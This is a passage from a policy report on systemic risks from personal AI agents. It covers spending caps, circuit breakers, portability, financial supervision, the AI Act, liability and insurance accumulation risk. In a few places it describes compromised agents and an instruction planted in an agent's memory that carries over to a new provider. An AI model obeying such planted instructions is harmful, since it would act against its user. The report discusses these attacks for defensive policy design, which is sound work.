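A spending cap protects one user better than it protects the system. With a cap of $20 a day, a compromised agent can't empty its user's account, but an attacker who controls 50 million agents can still take $1 billion in a day. Banks could also limit the total that any new recipient can receive from agents before someone reviews the payments. An attacker could get around this limit, but would have to open and manage thousands of accounts.

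Delays give people time to find an attack. If banks held agents' first payments to a new recipient for 24 hours and the provider discovered a fraud six hours later, the banks could still cancel all of those payments. But small thefts can go unnoticed for more than a day, and some honest payments can't wait that long, such as one to a plumber who won't start work until the money arrives.

Asking users to confirm an agent's actions works best when the agent rarely asks, because users who approve 30 harmless requests a day will probably approve a harmful one too. Agents should ask about steps that are hard to reverse, such as a bank transfer, and let users undo the rest. If possible, the confirmation should come from outside the agent. If the bank's own app shows the recipient and the amount, a compromised agent can't hide them.

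Random delays can reduce crowding by spreading out agents' requests. If a million agents react to a cancellation within the same minute, the airline gets a million requests in that minute. If each waits a random time of up to half an hour, the airline gets about 33,000 a minute, and later agents can see which seats have gone. Random delays also spread out retries after an outage. They don't create more seats, however. An agent that skips the wait also gets first choice, so the airline may have to enforce the rule by drawing lots among requests that arrive in the same period. Software should choose the delay rather than the model, because in the crowding game run by Chong and colleagues, models given a random number mostly didn't follow it.

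### Circuit breakers that stop everyone

A circuit breaker automatically stops traffic or transactions when they exceed a limit or too many of them fail. A bank could use one to pause agents' transfers during a suspected attack or a run. An overloaded service can use one to turn requests away before it collapses. OpenAI's protective controls turned requests away during its outage of 19 July 2026. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would strengthen its circuit breakers and retry limits, and test them against more kinds of failure.

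A badly designed circuit breaker can spread a local problem to other services. Suppose four airlines normally get 100 agent requests a second each, and each airline's breaker blocks all agents when traffic passes 150. A storm raises the first airline's traffic to 200, so its breaker trips. The blocked agents turn to the other three airlines, whose traffic rises to about 167 each. Their breakers trip too, and no agent can book anything, even though the four airlines together could have handled 600 requests a second and received only 500.

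If the first airline had served 150 requests and turned away 50, each of the other airlines would have received about 117, and every agent could have tried to book. A breaker should therefore reduce traffic before stopping it completely, put urgent requests first and give people another way to reach the service, such as a phone line. Separate limits for each provider's agents would also help keep a fault in one provider's agents from locking out the rest, but they make little difference if nearly all the agents use one provider.

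An attacker could also trip a breaker by sending a flood of fake requests. If companies buy the same breaker with the same settings, one event may trip them all. Different thresholds reduce that risk but make it harder to predict what will happen when something goes wrong.

### Moving an agent to another provider

A backup agent is much more useful if it has the first agent's memory, permissions and unfinished tasks. Users can already move some of this. Mail and calendars usually stay with their own services, passwords can stay in an independent manager, and OpenClaw users can keep their files and attach a different model.

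Tool standards can let a developer connect a tool to several companies' models without writing a new connector for each one. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 and other companies have since adopted. But the protocol doesn't transfer the user's permissions, and a service may refuse an agent it doesn't recognise.

Memory is harder to move. A list of allergies can be copied as plain text, but a provider may also store summaries, search indexes and rankings of what matters, which may be useless to another provider. Models can also respond differently to the same notes. "Prefers quiet hotels" might lead one model to pay £10 more and another to pay £100 more. Anthropic found that each of its own models behaved slightly differently and needed adjustment, and it now restricts model-specific instructions to the models they were written for.

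The record of unfinished tasks may matter most during an outage. It should include each purchase's idempotency key so that a backup agent could retry a payment without charging the user twice. The user must be able to reach the record while the provider is down, for example through a regularly updated copy on their phone.

A portable file puts a person's habits, contacts and plans in one place for a thief to steal. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the old agent's memory, the file may also carry it to the new agent. Encryption protects the file from thieves but doesn't remove planted instructions, so the new provider would need to check imported notes as carefully as a stranger's email.

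### Which measures help with which failures

In the table, "evidence" means an experiment, operating experience or a model built on real data, nearly always from something other than personal agents. "Proposed" means the case rests on reasoning or theory. A dash means little or no effect.

| Measure | Outages | Attacks | Similar decisions | Provider's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Evidence | Can delay security fixes | Proposed | – |
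| Separate cells | Evidence | Proposed | – | – |
| Second provider | Evidence | Indirect evidence | Evidence of a partial benefit | Proposed |
| Separately trained models | – | Proposed | Proposed, with proofs for simple models | – |
| Local or open-weight fallback | Proposed | Can add a weaker target | – | One reported case |
| Caps, delays and confirmation | – | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed, if banks enforce them |
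| Randomised timing | Proposed | – | Proposed | – |
| Circuit breakers | Evidence, but can spread an outage | Proposed | Proposed | – |
| Portable memory and credentials | Proposed | Can carry an attack along | – | Proposed |

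## Supervision, liability and insurance

Staged releases, spare capacity and separate cells cost a provider money, but many of the people they protect aren't its customers. Providers therefore have too little reason to prevent failures that affect many agents at once. Governments and insurers can partly correct this, and they have the most experience of trying in the financial sector.

### Why too little prevention is the default

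Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that all of one provider's agents fail together and cause $2 billion in damage. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year would halve that chance. The provider would bear only 5% of the damage, through refunds and lost customers.

- The provider would spend $10 million a year to avoid $1 million of expected loss.
- Society as a whole would spend $10 million a year to avoid $20 million of expected loss.

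Users may not make up the difference. If they bear 40% of the damage, the safeguard is worth $8 million a year to them, so they and the provider together are still $1 million short of its cost. The other 55% falls on airlines, banks and people who have no agent and can't get through on the phone. A single user has even less reason to act, because one subscription won't change what the provider buys, and few users could tell which providers have the safeguard.

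Fear of losing customers can give a provider enough reason to buy the safeguard. For example, a provider with $12 billion a year in subscription revenue would buy it if it expected to lose a tenth of that revenue for a year after such a failure. But customers leave only if they have a better alternative, which is less likely when one provider hosts most agents.

### How finance supervises shared suppliers

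The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology. It also lets the three EU financial supervisory authorities oversee critical suppliers directly. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) reports that the authorities collected these registers and chose the first critical suppliers by assessing each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, a supplier then has six weeks to object, and companies that serve only their own group or one country are exempt.

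The UK Treasury designates "critical third parties" after consulting the Bank of England and two other regulators. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says the criteria include whether disruption could threaten the financial system's stability or confidence in it. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported five more on 17 November.

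| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Powers over suppliers | Request information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations, with penalties in some circumstances | Gather information, assess resilience, make and enforce rules |
| Suppliers on the list | 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft | Nine: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |
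| Dedicated AI developers on the list | None | None |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to AI models through their clouds, so supervisors may already see part of that business. OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list, though that may change in the EU. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said dedicated AI developers would probably meet DORA's test in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The official who directs the joint oversight said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable.

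In Britain, a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate both AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, but so far the Treasury has designated only cloud providers (Financial Institutions News, *Government announces first critical third party designations*, 2026). Banks already depend considerably on third-party AI. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that it had reached 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026).

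This kind of supervision takes a long time to build. HM Treasury (2024) reports that a Bank of England committee began monitoring the risk in 2017 and concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few suppliers could threaten stability without more direct oversight. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the first designations came three years later. By comparison, Muse passed 3 million weekly users within a month of its launch. The regulators are still deciding who pays for the oversight and want views by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

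It is too early to know how well either regime works. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. DORA's first annual incident report attributed about a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That figure is based on the number of incidents, so it is of little use for estimating how severe a rare, large one would be.

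### When the customers are people and not banks

Both regimes protect the public only through financial firms. An agent that moves its user's savings works for the depositor, so its provider isn't a supplier to the bank. If a million such agents withdrew money because of the same false rumour, the bank's regulators would have to deal with the run, but these regimes might give them no power over the provider whose model started it. UK oversight also covers only the services a company sells to the financial sector, so regulators would have no say if a provider on the list changed its consumer agents.

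The tests are also too narrow. If agents failed to reorder medicine for 100,000 people, the harm could be severe without threatening any bank. Supervisors would struggle to apply a wider test because no register shows which people depend on which model, wallet or password manager.

A bigger difference is that both regimes assume the customer can manage supplier risk. Banks remain responsible for that risk, and they have lawyers, engineers and contracts to help. Someone who pays $20 a month for an agent has none of these. The regimes also concern resilience, so they don't deal with steering, where an agent works reliably but favours its provider's business partners.

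Reed and colleagues argue that regulation should cover developers and other suppliers, because no company in the chain fully understands how an AI system works. They would divide responsibility according to what each company knows, controls and could have prevented. Their proposal concerns regulated firms that use AI, and would keep those firms primarily responsible. With a personal agent there is usually no such firm, which strengthens the case for duties on the provider.

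### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the model itself. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission first used its enforcement powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers for information about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

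These duties are poorly suited to outages. The Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, but a login failure can make any model unavailable, so a provider could argue that the duties don't cover it. The duty to report incidents covers serious harm, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A three-hour outage that made people miss flights would probably not qualify.

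The Act allows the Commission to consider how many users a model has when deciding whether to impose the extra duties, but it doesn't limit that number. It also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The ban could cover an agent that tricked people out of their savings, but it is unlikely to cover one that cost each user 80 cents a year.

The Digital Services Act is more promising for dealing with political steering. Hacker and colleagues list the four kinds of systemic risk that very large platforms must assess under the Act, including harm to civic discourse and elections. Reminding only some users to vote would fit that description. But the law was written for platforms and search engines, and a personal agent may not count as either.

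### Switching rules and the American commitments

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud services to let customers move their data to a rival and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. It isn't clear whether a consumer's personal agent counts as a cloud service under the Act. EU privacy law also gives people a right to take data they have provided to a company. Regulators have read that right as excluding what the company infers, and much of an agent's memory consists of inferences. A user could probably take the sentence "my sister can't eat nuts" but not the agent's estimate of how much the user will pay for a quiet hotel.

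The Digital Markets Act is stricter. It bars "gatekeepers", the largest platforms, from ranking their own products above rivals', and requires some of their services to work with competitors'. But these duties apply only to services the Commission has designated. Google and Meta are gatekeepers for other services, which doesn't automatically bring Gemini Spark or Muse under the Act. None of these laws requires a provider to keep serving someone it wants to drop, a gap Constantin pointed out in the Cursor dispute.

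The United States relies on voluntary commitments, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps concern how a company organises its safety work, and they don't limit downtime or market share or forbid secret commissions. The January standards could require auditors to check for some of these problems, and an auditor with access to logs could detect steering much more easily than a user could.

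| | Outages | Concentration | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Reports of serious incidents only | User numbers can trigger duties | Bans manipulation that causes significant harm |
| Switching and platform rules | No duty to provide a backup | Make leaving easier, if they apply | Ban self-preference by designated services |
| US commitments | No specific duty reported | No limit reported | May depend on the January standards |

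### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Liability could correct the incentive without requiring specific safeguards. The provider in the example would buy the $10 million safeguard if it had to pay for at least half of the damage.

Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law that makes the person who uses an automated system responsible for the contracts it makes, unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in an unintended way. In a country that adopts this rule, a user whose agent books the wrong flight must normally pay the airline and then try to recover the money from the provider. They add that responsibility for a faulty tool usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the fault and taken precautions. A provider can often truthfully say that nobody foresaw what its model did.

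A new EU directive on product liability, due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and removes the need to prove fault. It covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, such as those from a missed flight or a slightly worse hotel.

Small losses are a problem under any liability rule because nobody sues over 80 cents. Very large losses are also a problem because a provider worth $500 million can't pay a $2 billion claim, so it has no financial reason to worry about the last $1.5 billion. Governments deal with this in other industries by requiring companies to buy insurance, which works only if insurers are willing to sell it.

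### Accumulation risk

Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one event will lead to many claims. It matters to them because they must hold enough money for a bad year as well as an average one.

An insurer with 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 claim, faces average claims of $10 million a year, or $1,000 per policy, whether or not the claims are related. If they are unrelated, the total will almost never exceed $13 million, so the insurer needs about $3 million in reserve on top of that average. If they all come from one shared model, it needs $990 million in reserve for the one year in a hundred when every customer claims. If holding reserves costs 8% a year, the break-even premium is about $1,020 in the first case and $8,900 in the second. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, can use the same reserves to back hurricane and earthquake cover, so the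 real gap would be smaller, but still large enough to put off many buyers.

The wording of a policy also matters more when claims are related. Suppose a faulty update costs 10,000 users $500 each, and the provider's policy requires it to pay the first $10,000 of each event. The insurer owes $4.99 million if the update counts as one event, but nothing if each user's loss counts as a separate event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers consider specifying in advance what makes claims related.

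The same proposal treats dependence on three model providers as a serious source of accumulation risk, because a defect at one can affect everything built on it. Its two reassurances are that providers run several families of models and that most developers keep a hot backup.

Recent events only partly support the claim about backups. Cursor had other companies' models to fall back on when OpenAI announced its withdrawal, but Windsurf's free users lost direct access to Claude 3 models, and on 3 September 2026 three large providers had trouble at once. In November 2026 the European Central Bank was still advising financial firms to map their dependencies on AI and cloud suppliers and to plan fallbacks across several of them, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. This advice suggests that working backups were not yet normal.

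A backup provider also needs enough spare capacity. If three providers each had 27% of the market and one failed, the rest of the market would need capacity for about 37% more work than it already handled. An insurer that gives a discount for having a backup should ask when the customer last tested it, and check whether the insurer's other customers all plan to use the same one.

### What insurers exclude

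Most existing cover for AI losses is "silent", meaning that a policy written for something else neither mentions AI nor excludes it. A travel insurer, for instance, might pay for a missed connection without asking whether an agent had booked it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that insurers are carrying this risk without charging for it. It cites surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

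Insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers should instead cover AI explicitly, and that limits in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030. But it also advises them to exclude currently uninsurable risks, such as losses from the failure of an upstream model provider. Although that exclusion is sensible for an insurer, it would leave businesses uncovered for the event that gets worst when many of them depend on the same provider.

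The proposal's lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business, which has a financial interest in the market's growth. The advice to exclude provider failures goes against that interest, which makes it more credible.

Published estimates of large technology failures suggest that insurance would cover only a small part of the loss. In 2018, Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that an outage of three to six days at a leading cloud company in the US would cost businesses $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. After the CrowdStrike failure in 2024, the insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion and estimated that insurance would cover 10% to 20%. Neither estimate is for the failure of an AI model, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls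 on insurers and regulators to commission scenarios for such a failure.

The proposal's own worst case starts with an AI catastrophe that does about $100 billion in direct damage. Losses could grow to several trillion dollars in output if the catastrophe triggered a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. Something similar happened after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when terrorism cover collapsed, construction projects stopped and aircraft were grounded. For losses this large, the proposal suggests catastrophe bonds, a fund that model developers own jointly, and government guarantees. Governments would have to charge for a guarantee, because a free one would weaken providers' incentive to prevent the failure.

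Insurance can also improve safety directly. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. An insurer of agents could require staged releases or charge lower premiums when backups have been tested. The recommendation that insurers work with model providers to track how customers use AI needs more care, because for personal agents it would give another company a view of people's private affairs.

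### Treating a dominant provider as a utility

AI may be an industry that tends towards a few large suppliers whatever governments do. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* quotes a Bank of England group's view that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision", particularly in models and computing. If so, breaking up a dominant provider may achieve little, and regulating it like an electricity network makes more sense. A regulator could require it to serve everyone on equal terms, give notice before closing an account, keep spare capacity and charge approved prices. These duties would curb much of the provider's power over users and some of the outage risk.

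There are substantial objections to regulating a provider as a utility. A utility regulator normally sets prices from a company's costs, and AI costs change too quickly for that to work well. A duty to serve everyone could make it harder to cut off a fraudster. Utility status also tends to protect the incumbent, since a company with guaranteed customers and an established regulator is difficult to displace. It would also give the government another way to put pressure on the provider, which is a concern after the disputes over Claude in 2026. No provider of personal agents is dominant yet. The duties on notice and continuity still seem worth having, and governments could impose them without controlling prices.

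### Capping a provider's share

A cap on each provider's share of agents would directly reduce concentration. If one provider has 70% of agents and three others have 10% each, a 40% cap that left the others with 20% each would cut the sum of squared shares from 0.52 to 0.28. The variance of the fraction of agents down would fall by 46% if the providers failed independently, but by only 25% if their failures had a correlation of 0.3.

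To get there, 30% of all users would have to move, which is 15 million people in a market of 50 million. Many would have to leave the agent they prefer, which may also be the safest one. A cap also needs a reliable count, and regulators could easily count the wrong thing. For example, four brands with 25% each would comply even if they all ran on the same model or paid through the same wallet.

American banking has a milder version. Federal law generally stops a bank from buying another if the combined bank would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits, but lets a bank grow past 10% by attracting customers. A similar rule for agents would stop a provider from becoming dominant through acquisitions, without forcing it to turn customers away. It would not limit a provider that grew because it had the best product or the most popular messaging app.

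### Incident reports and tests of agents' choices

Reporting duties are cheaper and would be useful even if concentration never gets much worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, plus a voluntary, anonymous system like the one NASA runs for aviation. For personal agents, a report would be most useful if it gave the number of agents affected, the component that failed, how long repairs took and what happened to unfinished tasks. Researchers could then estimate how failures coincide instead of assuming the numbers, as Nagaraj and Lee had to. Providers can reasonably object that detailed reports might help attackers, so regulators would have to delay or withhold some details.

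Incident reports miss changes in agents' behaviour, because an update that shifts millions of purchases may not look like an incident. Regulators could require providers to compare the old and new versions on the same errands before each major update. A provider might have to explain any change that moved more than, say, 5% of purchases in a category from one seller to another. A regulator could also run the same errands on several providers' agents, a comparison no provider can make from its own logs.

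It is hard to decide how much similarity between agents is too much. Jo and colleagues showed that the answer depends on the baseline, and some agreement is desirable, such as when all agents recognise that a bridge is closed. A fixed limit on agreement would therefore be a mistake. Requiring providers to measure and explain large shifts is easier to defend, but the cost would be hardest on small providers, which could increase concentration.

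### Rules that make providers more alike

Common rules can make providers more likely to fail together, which is the risk the rules are supposed to reduce. If every provider has to pass the same security test, each will train its models against the same attacks and may overlook the same weaknesses. Shared auditors and insurers' standard requirements could have a similar effect. For example, four providers might each have a 1% chance a year of missing a serious flaw. A common checklist might halve that chance but make them all miss the same flaws. Every user would then be safer, but the chance of all four failing together would rise from one in 100 million to one in 200. The first figure assumes that the providers' failures are completely independent. Real providers' failures aren't, so the true increase would be smaller.

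The industry may adopt common rules without waiting for governments. According to Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026), the three companies are working on a self-regulatory body modelled on those in finance, and this body might need a law to avoid competition problems. It could spread news of an attack within hours, but it could also lead its members to adopt the same filter.

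Regulators can reduce this side effect by specifying the result and letting providers choose the method. A rule might require a provider to restore urgent tasks within two hours without prescribing which backup it uses. Testers could also keep some attacks secret and vary them between providers. Varying the attacks makes results harder to compare, though, and a small provider might prefer to be told exactly what to do. Uniform rules are probably still worth it for basic precautions such as staged releases and idempotency keys, because the known failures they prevent are more common than the hypothetical failures they might cause at many providers at once. The argument for variety is stronger for safety filters and training methods, where nobody yet knows which approach is best.
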